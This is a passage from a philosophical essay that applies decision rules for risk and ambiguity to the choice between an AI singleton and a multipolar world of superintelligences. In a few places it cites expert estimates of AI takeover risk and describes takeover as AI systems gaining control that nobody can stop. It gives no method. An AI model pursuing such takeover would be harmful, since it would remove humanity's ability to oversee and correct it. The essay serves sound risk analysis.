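The web page *Should we build ASI* poses a more useful kind of question: how would you vote in a global referendum on building a superintelligence with a 90% chance of utopia, including cures for all diseases and wealth for everyone, and a 10% chance of killing everyone? If extinction is worth 0 and utopia 1, a risk-neutral voter should vote no only if she values the future without superintelligence above 0.9. With k = 2, the threshold falls to 0.81. A "no" could therefore reflect caution, contentment with life as it is, or both. To tell them apart,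 a survey would have to vary the odds and ask people how much better than the present they think utopia would be.

### The world's total or one's own difference

A person who is cautious about the future may dislike risk in how much value the world contains, or in how much difference she herself makes. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that only the first kind of risk aversion is compatible with pure benevolence, by which they mean wanting whatever is better for the world.

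The choice in the standard example can depend on whether we score the world's total or only the difference made on Earth. Suppose distant civilisations will produce either nothing or 1,000 units, with equal chances, whatever happens on Earth. With k = 2, the world's total scores higher with the singleton (278) than with the multipolar world (275.7). If we picture the score as the worse result of two runs, luck elsewhere now determines which run is worse half the time. In those cases, Earth's expected result in the worse run is its ordinary average, which is higher with the singleton. If the total elsewhere could take many widely spaced values, the choice would be close to risk-neutral. A person who considered only the difference made on Earth would still score the singleton at 16 and the multipolar world at 24.3.

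So someone who gives extra weight to bad totals, and who believes the universe holds a great deal of uncertain value, has little reason to reject the singleton on grounds of risk. She could keep her caution by counting only humanity's own contribution. But Greaves and colleagues show that aversion to risk in the difference one makes can lead people to choose options that are worse by first-order dominance. Ceilings on humanity's contribution had the same fault.

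They also show that it can make a group defeat its own purpose. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed, so if both men choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives between them. But each wants to be sure that he personally makes a difference, so both choose the safe project. Together they still save four lives, but they also do the harm twice. Rival AI developers or charities that all insist on visible successes of their own could make the same mistake.

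The two attitudes also lead to opposite conclusions about spending money to prevent catastrophes. Any one donation will almost certainly not be what prevents extinction. That discourages a donor who fears making no difference, but not one who fears the catastrophe itself. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* quantifies the contrast by comparing projects on existential risk, global health and animal welfare. It applies Buchak's rule both to the state of the world and to the difference a donation makes.

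When the rule applies to the state of the world, the cost-effectiveness of projects on existential risk depends heavily on how long their benefits last. If the benefits last between 10,000 and 100,000 years, these projects are from five to about a hundred times as cost-effective as the next-best option, similar to the result for a risk-neutral donor. If the benefits last only 100 to 1,000 years, they are about as cost-effective as campaigns to free hens from cages. When the rule applies to the difference the donor makes, even slight risk aversion makes the more speculative of these projects worse than doing nothing, because they might fail or backfire. Rethink Priorities describes the models as works in progress.

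It also shows how much caution it takes to reject existential risk projects, using a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. Someone who would insist on at least 3%, and who applied that caution to the difference she herself makes, would fund none of the existential risk projects in the comparison. Her caution corresponds to a k of about 1.3 on the pᵏ curve, which is less than it takes to reject the singleton.

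## When the probabilities themselves are unknown

So far each future has had a known chance of success, 40% for the singleton and 90% for the multipolar world. A cautious person might be more troubled by doubts about these figures than by the gamble itself. Economists call a choice risky if the chooser knows the probabilities and ambiguous if she doesn't. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, other things equal.

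### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published the classic case for taking ambiguity aversion seriously. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You draw one ball from an urn of your choice and win $100 if it has a specified colour. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour wins.

No single set of probabilities fits these choices. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins must think the second urn gives red less than a 50% chance. If she also prefers the first urn when black wins, she must think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about pessimism, since a fixed guess that the unknown urn is short of one colour would make it the better urn when the other colour wins.

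The earlier kinds of caution can't explain the pattern either. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so it makes no difference how quickly the value of extra money declines. Putting extra weight on bad outcomes leads to the same contradiction, because Buchak's function R gives winning a lower weight only when winning is less probable.

### How far apart the experts are

The odds that matter for superintelligence are much more like the second urn than the first. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that in November Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told a Toronto audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member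 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he thought the risk for the next year alone was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

Other figures are further apart. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Yann LeCun's view that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who gave 10–20%, said anyone who gives such numbers is making a wild guess.

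These estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Some mean extinction and others mean the loss of human control, over periods from one year to an unlimited future. But people also disagree when they are asked the same question. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) describes a 2022 forecasting exercise in which 169 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In nearly every group the answers ran from 0% to about 75%, and the highest group median was 4.75%.

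None of these is an estimate for a singleton. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals are in control and nobody can stop them, which would also be true if several rival AIs divided the Earth between them. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would be a singleton even though no AI had taken over. The closest thing to an estimate of whether a singleton's aims would be good is Christiano's opinion, reported in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence. That opinion doesn't cover how well several approaches might work together, or what the people in control would want.

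### Judging by the lowest expected value

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who can't settle on one set of probabilities, known as maxmin expected utility. The chooser keeps every probability assignment she finds plausible, works out an option's expected utility under each, and judges the option by the lowest result. In symbols, the score of an option f is

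min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

where C is the set of probability assignments, u is utility and E_p is the average under p. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes this as a worst-case calculation, but the worst case here is the least favourable set of odds. Plain maximin considers only the worst outcome, which is 0 units in both futures.

The rule explains Ellsberg's choices. If the unknown urn could have anything from 40 to 60 red balls, the lowest expected winnings from a bet on either red or black are $40, compared with $50 from the known urn.

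In the standard example, suppose a person will say only that a singleton has a 10% to 70% chance of turning out well and a multipolar world an 80% to 100% chance. The midpoints are the familiar 40% and 90%. With linear value, the singleton's expected value is between 10 and 70 units and the multipolar world's is between 24 and 30. Judged by the lowest figures, 10 and 24, the multipolar world wins.

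This makes research that narrows the range of probabilities unexpectedly important. If better evidence narrowed the singleton's range from 10–70% to 30–50%, the midpoint would still be 40%, so singletons would look no safer on average. But the singleton's lowest expected value would rise to 30 units, which would be enough for it to be chosen.

### Less extreme rules

Judging every option by its least favourable odds is about as pessimistic as one can be about probabilities. A rule that goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951 instead takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes the modern version, in which putting all the weight on the lowest value gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. A person who puts more than half the weight on the lowest value is averse to ambiguity, and one who puts less than half on it seeks ambiguity.

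| Weight on the lowest expected value | Singleton | Multipolar world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 27 |
| 0.6 | 34 | 26.4 |
| 0.74 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 24 |

If the weight is w, the singleton scores 70 − 60w and the multipolar world scores 30 − 6w. The singleton scores higher whenever w is below about 0.74, so a moderate dislike of unknown odds is not enough to reject it.

A person can both dislike ambiguity and give extra weight to bad outcomes. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, treats the two attitudes as independent, since the attitude to risk is about how much an outcome of known probability should count, while the attitude to ambiguity is about what to do when the probability is in doubt. To allow for both, she calculates the risk-weighted score under each probability assignment and then mixes the lowest and highest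 scores.

With k = 2, the singleton's score runs from 1 to 49 and the multipolar world's from 19.2 to 30. The singleton now scores higher only if the weight on the lowest score is below 0.51, so even a slight aversion to ambiguity is enough to make someone this cautious about bad outcomes choose the multipolar world. If she gives the two extremes equal weight, the singleton scores slightly higher, 25 to 24.6, although it scored lower, 16 to 24.3, when the probabilities were exactly 40% and 90%. This happens because the probabilities are squared, so a rise from 40% to 70% raises the singleton's score by more than a fall from 40% to 10% lowers it.

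Both of these rules ignore everything between the extremes. The smooth model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) uses all the probability assignments, but requires the chooser to say how likely each is to be right. She works out the expected utility under each assignment, applies a function φ to it, and averages the results. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, she dislikes "the dispersion of expected utilities across priors" (*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, 2026). Suppose the singleton's chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, and the multipolar world's is equally likely to be 80% or 100%. If φ is the square root, the singleton is as good as a sure 33 units and the multipolar world as good as 27. If φ is the logarithm, which is more concave, the figures are 26.5 and 26.8, so the multipolar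 world is slightly better.

### Which future is less well understood?

Whether people who dislike ambiguity should oppose a singleton depends on the ranges. Those used above made the multipolar world the better understood future. If the multipolar world's chance of success could be as low as 20%, its lowest expected value would be 6 units against the singleton's 10, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would favour the singleton. So would Hurwicz's rule, at every weight.

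With these payoffs, the singleton has the higher minimum whenever its lowest plausible chance of success is more than 30% of the multipolar world's. Someone who uses the same lowest chance of success for both futures should therefore choose the singleton, even if she thinks catastrophe may be almost certain, as long as that chance isn't zero.

There are good reasons to think the singleton is the less well understood of the two. The world has never had one, and everything would depend on the aims of a single agent, perhaps of a kind nobody had built before. By contrast, humanity has long lived with many powers, including several decades in which some had nuclear weapons.

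On the other hand, that record concerns human states, whose leaders think at about the same speed and cannot copy themselves. The fate of a world of superintelligences would depend on several unknowns, such as how correlated their failures were and whether attack was easier than defence. A singleton's fate would depend mainly on whether its aims are good and stay good, a hard but narrower question. Researchers can also test for bad aims in weaker systems.

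History is most useful for predicting the first few decades of a multipolar world, but almost all of the value at stake lies much later, so a lower limit of 80% is hard to defend. A person who is strongly averse to ambiguity might reasonably prefer many powers for the next twenty years and have no firm preference about the next million years.

### Hedging between theories

Ambiguity aversion also gives people a reason to spread their bets if the unknown probabilities are connected in the right way. Buchak imagines a donor with $200 and two charities. Each $100 does 2 units of good if a charity's approach works and 1 unit if it doesn't. The two approaches depend on opposing scientific theories, so one has a 25% chance of working and the other has a 75% chance, but the donor doesn't know which is which. Giving everything to one charity has an expected benefit of either 2.5 or 3.5 units. Splitting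 the money has an expected benefit of 3 units in either case, so a donor who dislikes ambiguity should split it. If both charities could have a 25% chance at once, splitting would not help, because a divided donation would be just as ambiguous.

The same can happen with the two futures. Suppose two theories are credible. On the first, superintelligences are hard to align but easy to defend against, so a singleton has a 10% chance of success and a multipolar world 100%. On the second, alignment is easy but attack beats defence, so a singleton has a 70% chance and a multipolar world 20%.

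| | First theory | Second theory | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Multipolar world | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| A coin toss between them | 20 | 38 | 20 |

Choosing between the two futures by coin toss has a higher minimum expected value than choosing either one outright. The same arithmetic also favours more serious compromises, such as a council of several powers with a joint force strong enough to stop any one of them, if their success doesn't depend on a single theory being right.

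Buchak also shows that a dislike of ambiguity is different from a special concern about disasters. She compares a programme that almost certainly does a little good, "existential insurance" that lowers the chance of something terrible, and an "existential lottery" that raises the chance of something wonderful. She values the terrible outcome at −100, ordinary life at 0 and the wonderful outcome at 100, and assumes that each programme adds 1 unit on average. A person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes ranks the insurance first and the lottery last.

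If the insurance and the lottery might each change the probability by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, their expected benefits range from 0.5 to 1.5 units. A person who dislikes only ambiguity then prefers the reliable programme and ranks the insurance and the lottery equally. Ambiguity aversion is therefore distinct from concern about catastrophe, and it can count against a speculative safety project as easily as against a speculative utopia.

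### The world's value and one's own contribution

As explained in the previous section, a large and uncertain amount of value elsewhere in the universe pushes a person who gives extra weight to bad totals towards risk neutrality. Ambiguity elsewhere doesn't have this effect if it is unconnected with the odds on Earth. Suppose distant civilisations will produce an expected total between 0 and 1,000 units. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule adds the lowest figure, 0, to both of Earth's futures, so the multipolar world still scores higher, by 24 to 10. In Buchak's terms, an ambiguity-averse person who prefers one gamble to another will still prefer it when she already holds a third gamble whose probabilities are independent of theirs.

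But it still matters whether she dislikes ambiguity about the world or about her own contribution. Greaves and colleagues give the example of Catalina, who can improve her country's policies after an election, but only if she has already befriended the winning party. Nobody knows the parties' chances. If she wants her own contribution to be free of ambiguity, she should befriend both. If she cares about ambiguity in how well the country does, she should concentrate on the party that would otherwise govern worse, because she would then have the most influence if the country ends up with the worse government.

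Donors who avoid work on existential risk because its effects are so hard to estimate may be making the same substitution. Greaves and colleagues point out that the danger of extinction is already extremely ambiguous, and that there is no particular reason to think efforts to reduce that danger make the world's prospects more ambiguous.

People who dislike ambiguity in their own contributions can also leave everyone worse off. In another of their examples, two women each bet on one of Ellsberg's urns to save lives. Bussaba wins if the ball drawn from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if hers is red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and the equivalent of 10.5 with the unknown one. If the unknown urn's chance of black is between 40% and 60%, each woman prefers the known urn when her weight on the lowest expectation is above 0.62. But only one ball is drawn from each urn, so if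 both women bet on the same urn, exactly one of them wins. They are therefore certain to save the equivalent of 10.5 lives if both choose the unknown urn, but only 10 if both choose the known one.

### Where do the ranges come from?

One objection to all these rules is that the ranges are as arbitrary as the single numbers they replace. The multipolar world ranks above the singleton if the singleton's lowest chance is 10% and below it if that chance is 25%, and we have no experimental basis for choosing between these figures. Including every figure that somebody has proposed could make the ranges too wide to be useful. If each future's chance could be anything from 0% to 100%, both have a lowest expected value of zero, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule gives no way to choose between them. Shendruk calls a single estimate of doom "a hunch with a percent sign", and using two such estimates as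 the ends of a range doesn't make them evidence.

Defenders can reply that a single figure of 40% is no better founded and hides how little anyone knows. This is a fair answer to someone who insists on exact probabilities, but it leaves open how wide the range should be. A wide range is also hard to interpret. In *The preference lattice*, Curello and Sinander (2020) prove a general result which implies that, under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, enlarging the set of probabilities makes the chooser more ambiguity-averse, in an appropriate sense. So someone who adopts a range of 10–70% may have poor evidence, or may just be cautious about evidence that others would call fairly good. Hurwicz's rule and the smooth model give caution a separate parameter, but the smooth model also requires probabilities for the probabilities, which are no easier to justify.

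The ranges should matter less as knowledge improves. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe how ambiguity turns into risk as observations accumulate, with the competing probability assignments becoming more alike until choosing the worst of them makes no difference. This helps little if the decision has to be made before the evidence is available.

### Unwelcome advice and changes of mind

More troublingly, people who follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, like those who follow Buchak's, may refuse free information. Suppose a woman who follows the rule can have a sure 30 units or a project with a known 50% chance of producing 100 units and otherwise nothing. She chooses the project because its expected value is 50. An adviser then offers her a free prediction of whether it will succeed. Whether the project is going to succeed or fail, his chance of being right is somewhere between 10% and 90%, and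 she has no idea where in that range it falls.

If he predicts success, the project's chance of success is somewhere between 10% and 90%, because it equals his unknown reliability. If he predicts failure, the range is the same. Either way, the project's lowest expected value is 10 units, so she takes the sure 30. Because she can foresee this, she would give up almost 20 units to avoid hearing his prediction.

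The natural response is again to judge whole plans in advance. Going ahead whatever he says is still worth 50 units, but she must then stick to that plan after hearing him, even though applying the rule again at that point would lead her to abandon it. The coin toss between the two futures has the same problem. It scores 20 before the toss, but afterwards she faces a score of 10 if it comes up for the singleton and 6 if it comes up for the multipolar world, so she would want to toss again either way.

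*The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian, 2019) describes a case in which a preference for known odds leads to a worse result. A patient needs two doses of medicine, and each dose works like a draw from one of Ellsberg's urns, where the ball is put back after each draw. The treatment succeeds if the two balls match. Two draws from the known urn match half the time. If a fraction q of the balls in the unknown urn are red, two draws from it match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 50% if the colours are equally common, 58% if they are split 70 to 30, and never below 50%. A doctor who prefers known odds at each draw will use the known urn twice, even though the unknown urn is at least as good whatever it contains.

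Jabarian is criticizing a theory by the philosophers Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve, who hold that facing unknown odds is itself a burden on a patient. They claim only that a rational person may be averse to ambiguity, not that she must be. A doctor can also avoid the error by evaluating both draws together, since even Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule then ranks the unknown urn no lower than the known one. But she can still make the error if she decides one dose at a time. After a red ball comes out of the unknown urn, she may still think the chance of another could be far below 50% and switch to the known urn for the second draw.

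Governments will probably choose between a singleton and a multipolar world through a series of separate decisions about treaties, research projects and export rules, often on the advice of AI systems whose reliability they don't know. An ambiguity-averse government would therefore need a way to hold itself to a long-term plan even when new, inconclusive evidence made the plan look worse.

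## Judging by the worst case or by the greatest regret

The rules in the previous section still need a range of probabilities. Someone who trusts no range at all can leave probabilities out and simply compare what each option would lead to in each possible state of the world. The best-known rule of this kind is maximin, which tells us to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. In the notation of Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, it picks the action c that solves

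max over c of min over s of w(c, s),

where w(c, s) is the welfare that action c produces in state s.

Maximin is the extreme form of every kind of caution discussed so far. As k in Buchak's rule grows without limit, gains above the worst outcome lose all their weight. If a person who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule considers every probability from 0 to 1 plausible, the lowest expected value is the value of the worst outcome. Anderson and Zachary (2022) show in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that sharply diminishing value has the same effect. With the utility curve 1 − e^(−kx), the worst outcome determines the choice once its k is large enough, however improbable that outcome is.

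In the standard example both futures can end at 0 units, so maximin ranks them equally. But the singleton has a 60% chance of ending there, and the multipolar world only 10%. A person who follows Buchak's rule with any finite k above 1.48 prefers the multipolar world for that reason. Maximin, which is the limit of that rule as k grows, ignores the difference in probability that a cautious person would care about most.

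### Rawls's three conditions

The political philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what talents, wealth or position they would have in it, and he argued that they should choose by maximin. He did not recommend the rule for decisions in general. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three features of a situation that Rawls thought would justify it:

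- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has almost no confidence in them.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb, and he thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree.

The condition about probabilities comes closest to fitting the choice between a singleton and a multipolar world, because experts disagree so widely. But many people favour a multipolar world because they think it is less likely to end in disaster, which is already a judgement of probability. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, in which a probability lies between known limits. Someone who accepts ranges like those in the previous section faces only bounded uncertainty and would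 have to ignore her own estimates to use maximin.

The condition about a guaranteed minimum is not met. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls's principles secure equal basic rights for everyone and a guaranteed minimum of income and wealth. But a multipolar world guarantees nothing, and nearly everyone cares a great deal about getting more than 0 units.

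Even if a multipolar world could guarantee 30 units, the condition would hold only on some valuations. On a linear valuation, going from 30 units to 100 more than triples the value of the future. On the bounded valuation x/(x + 30), it still adds 54%. A person would care very little about the extra 70 units only if value levelled off much sooner, as on the curve 1 − e^(−x/10), where 30 units give 95% of the maximum. Whether Rawls's argument applies therefore depends on how value grows with resources.

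A singleton could clearly lead to outcomes that one can hardly accept, but so could a multipolar world, which could end in a war that kills everyone. Rejecting a singleton because of such outcomes makes sense only if the alternative has none.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin was irrational even as a rule for Rawls's imagined choosers. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975), he describes someone in New York with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a plane. Because the plane might crash, the worst outcome of going is death, which is worse than a poor job. Maximin therefore requires staying, no matter how safe the flight is or how much better the Chicago job would be. For the same reason, someone who followed the rule could never cross a street.

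Harsanyi concludes that maximin's basic fault is a lack of continuity, because a possible disaster determines the choice however small its probability becomes. He grants that maximin sometimes gives good advice, but thinks it does so only when maximising expected utility would do about as well.

A defender of Rawls can fairly answer that airlines have accident statistics, so the example doesn't meet the condition about probabilities. But the problem returns as soon as people begin to learn about the probabilities. Suppose researchers gradually move the estimated chance that a singleton fails from "unknown" to below one in a million. A person who sticks to maximin would still prefer a sure 30 units, and the rule doesn't specify when she should stop using it.

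### Precaution against which disaster?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a narrower principle on Rawls's conditions. As Sunstein recounts, Gardiner (2006) compares an option that brings either $100 or being shot with one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely any of these outcomes is, the second option seems wiser. Gardiner's principle recommends precautions against the worst case when all three of Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He thinks climate change qualifies, partly because the world economy can manage the cost of cutting emissions.

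Sunstein doubts that example because rapid cuts could raise energy prices and increase poverty. He also finds the limit to realistic threats puzzling, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has given it a low probability, and the chooser was supposed to be unable to assign probabilities. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle does not match people's intuitions even in the central cases, and that a collection of different practices, like those used in navigation, matches them better.

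Gardiner's principle is also hard to apply here because each future is a precaution against the other's dangers. Divided power guards against tyranny, while a singleton guards against war and reckless races.

*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it would probably make people worse off. A society that spent heavily on removing every conceivable catastrophe could have nothing left for very bad things that were almost certain to happen. But Sunstein defends the rule for some catastrophes. Critics often say that it assumes infinite risk aversion, and he replies that this objection presupposes probabilities, which the chooser lacks. He is also unconvinced by Milton Friedman's claim that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to everything. He argues that an observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two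 Labradors make, but that this doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty.

He suggests asking how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much we would lose by avoiding the option with the lower worst case. People can often answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose one option could turn out anywhere from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. If the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial, the second looks better, although maximin selects the first. If that difference is a matter of life and death, maximin is much more attractive.

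In the standard example, the worst cases are equal and the singleton's best case is 70 units better, so Sunstein's approach favours the singleton. If a failed singleton is instead worth −100 and a failed multipolar world −20, the singleton's worst case is 80 units worse and its best case is 70 units better, which is nearly an even trade. Sunstein thinks no simple rule can settle the hardest cases. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and AI is one of his examples.

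### When the worst case is worse than extinction

Those negative numbers stand for futures that are worse than nothing, such as lasting misery for vast numbers of people. With −100 for a failed singleton and −20 for a failed multipolar world, maximin selects the multipolar world at any odds, even if the singleton has a 99.9% chance of success. Swapping the two figures makes maximin select the singleton, again at any odds.

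At the standard odds, expected value and maximin give the same answer with both sets of figures. The singleton averages −20 units and the multipolar world 25 with the original figures, and 28 and 17 respectively after the swap. This fits Harsanyi's remark that maximin is sensible when expected utility supports it. The two rules give different answers only when failure becomes much less likely, which is where maximin is hardest to defend.

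It is also very unclear which future has the worse worst case. A cruel singleton could last as long as the universe can support it, while rival powers could carry out threats designed to be as horrible as possible. But the multipolar world could also collapse into a cruel singleton. If that outcome counts, the multipolar world's worst case is at least as bad as the singleton's, so maximin cannot favour the multipolar world. Gardiner might exclude this outcome as unrealistic, but even a small annual chance of collapse adds up over a century.

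Even more awkwardly, if a painless end to humanity is one of the options, maximin ranks it above both futures, because extinction is worth 0 and their worst cases are worth −20 and −100. Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction depends on particular odds and a certain degree of caution, but this one requires only the possibility that the future is worse than nothing. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's doubts about a quiet end offer a way out, because an attempt that could go horribly wrong has a worst case below 0.

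### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom (2013) raises a different problem with maximin in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. We can never rule out imminent extinction, because a physical catastrophe that began long ago in a distant galaxy could reach us at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case for every option. Under maximin, we should choose whatever would be best if extinction were imminent, which probably means holding a party instead of working on anything that would only bring benefits later.

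Bostrom's alternative, a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. In the standard example, if 30 units are acceptable, maxipok favours the multipolar world, which has a 90% chance of an acceptable outcome, over the singleton, which has a 40% chance. If at least 31 units are needed, the multipolar world has no chance of an acceptable outcome, and maxipok favours the singleton. Bostrom counts both extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes, so a future that uses only 30% of the reachable resources well might or might not count as one.

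The rule also ignores differences between acceptable futures. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0 but make the whole future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. Maxipok recommends the world government. But if a future without extinction or lock-in is worth 1, the future under the world government is worth 0.95, while the status quo averages 0.99. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) explains that caring only about existential risk would be justified if likely futures were nearly all either very good or very poor. The standard example doesn't meet this condition, because success is worth 30 units in one future and 100 in the other.

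Maxipok also doesn't help people who turned to maximin because they had no probabilities, since maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome requires estimating that probability.

### Breaking ties with leximin

Leximin breaks ties in maximin by comparing the next-worst outcomes, and then the next, until the options differ. Rawls used a version of this rule for people. As Harsanyi explains, it compares two societies by their worst-off members, then by their second-worst-off members, and so on. When the future is uncertain, the rule compares possible states of the world instead of people.

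Suppose alignment either works or fails and a multipolar order either holds or collapses, which gives four possible states. The singleton produces 100 units in the two states where alignment works and 0 in the others. The multipolar world produces 30 units in the two states where the order holds and 0 in the others. From worst to best, the singleton's results are 0, 0, 100 and 100, and the multipolar world's are 0, 0, 30 and 30. The two lists first differ in third place, where the singleton's result is better.

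Suppose an analyst splits "the order holds" into "the order holds peacefully" and "the order holds despite frequent crises", each still worth 30 units. There are now six states.

| States | Singleton, worst to best | Multipolar world, worst to best | Leximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 30, 30 | Singleton |
| "Order holds" divided in two | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 30, 30, 30, 30 | Multipolar world |
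| "Alignment works" divided in two | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 30, 30, 30 | Singleton |

The choice changes because describing a possibility in more detail gives it more entries in the list, even though the futures are the same. Leximin uses no probabilities, but the number of entries then affects the choice as a probability would. Dividing the world into equally likely states could fix this, but it requires knowing the probabilities that leximin was meant to avoid. With 100 such states and the standard odds, the singleton has 60 zeros and the multipolar world has 10, so the multipolar world wins when the eleventh-worst outcomes are compared.

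### Minimax regret

In a 1951 article that Manski quotes, the statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and warned that it can lead people to ignore relevant evidence, however much they have.

For example, suppose the multipolar world guarantees 30 units, while a singleton produces 100 if alignment works and 0 if it fails. Researchers have a test that predicts which will happen, and it is right 99% of the time in either case. They could plan to build the singleton only if the test is favourable. If alignment would work, this plan averages 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 30 = 99.3 units. If alignment would fail, it averages 0.99 × 30 = 29.7. Since 29.7 is less than 30, maximin rejects the plan and keeps the multipolar world whatever the test shows. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, in a class of choices between policies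 or medical treatments, maximin likewise preserves the status quo regardless of the data.

Savage's alternative was minimax regret. An option's regret in a given state is its shortfall from the best option available in that state. The rule selects the option whose greatest regret is smallest:

min over c of max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)],

where d ranges over all the available options. With the test, the obvious plan's regret is 0.7 if alignment would work and 0.3 if it would fail. Always building the singleton has a greatest regret of 30 and never building it has one of 70, so minimax regret recommends using the test.

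The rule can be applied to the four states without any test.

| State | Singleton | Multipolar world | Singleton's regret | Multipolar world's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment works, order holds | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Alignment works, order collapses | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Alignment fails, order holds | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Alignment fails, order collapses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greatest regret | | | 30 | 100 |

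The greatest regret from choosing the singleton is 30 and from choosing the multipolar world is 100, so minimax regret selects the singleton. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) lists minimax regret among the conservative rules of choice, but here it recommends the gamble. The rule treats missing a wonderful future as the same kind of loss as ending up in a terrible one, and in this example the possible loss from missing the wonderful future is larger.

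The last state in the table has no regret, since neither option would have done better. The same is true of Bostrom's catastrophe from a distant galaxy, so disasters that nobody can prevent no longer influence the choice. Anderson and Zachary consider this one of the rule's main attractions for planners, who have used it for flood defences and energy supplies. They also compared the two rules on problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the greatest regret gave 0.329. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost would have given 0.325, so minimax regret came close to the best possible result without using the probabilities.

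### How much depends on the list of states

The multipolar world's greatest regret, 100, occurs in the state where alignment works but the order collapses. If alignment and the order's survival are independent, that state has a probability of only 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. Leaving it out, on the grounds that aligned AIs would help keep the peace, would lower the multipolar world's greatest regret to 70, which is still more than the singleton's 30.

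But including the state changes the choice of someone with a square-root valuation. If she includes it, the greatest regrets are 5.5 for the singleton and 10 for the multipolar world, so she chooses the singleton. If she leaves it out, the multipolar world's greatest regret falls to 4.5 and she chooses that instead. Anderson and Zachary warn about this sensitivity, because planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up choosing a few scenarios just as arbitrarily.

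Averaging the regrets would avoid the problem, but it would require probabilities again. With independent states and linear value, the expected regret is 0.54 × 30 = 16.2 for the singleton and 0.36 × 70 + 0.04 × 100 = 29.2 for the multipolar world. The 13-unit difference equals the difference between their expected values, because minimising expected regret always leads to the same choice as maximising expected value.

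Futures worse than extinction can also reverse the result. If a failed singleton is worth −100 and a collapsed multipolar order −20, the greatest regret is 130 for the singleton and 120 for the multipolar world, so the multipolar world wins. If those two values are swapped, the greatest regrets are 50 and 200, and the singleton wins. When a collapsed order is worth 0, as in the table, the multipolar world wins only if a failed singleton is worth less than −70. Minimax regret therefore responds to terrible outcomes, but unlike maximin it also depends on what the other option would have achieved.

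### An option nobody chooses

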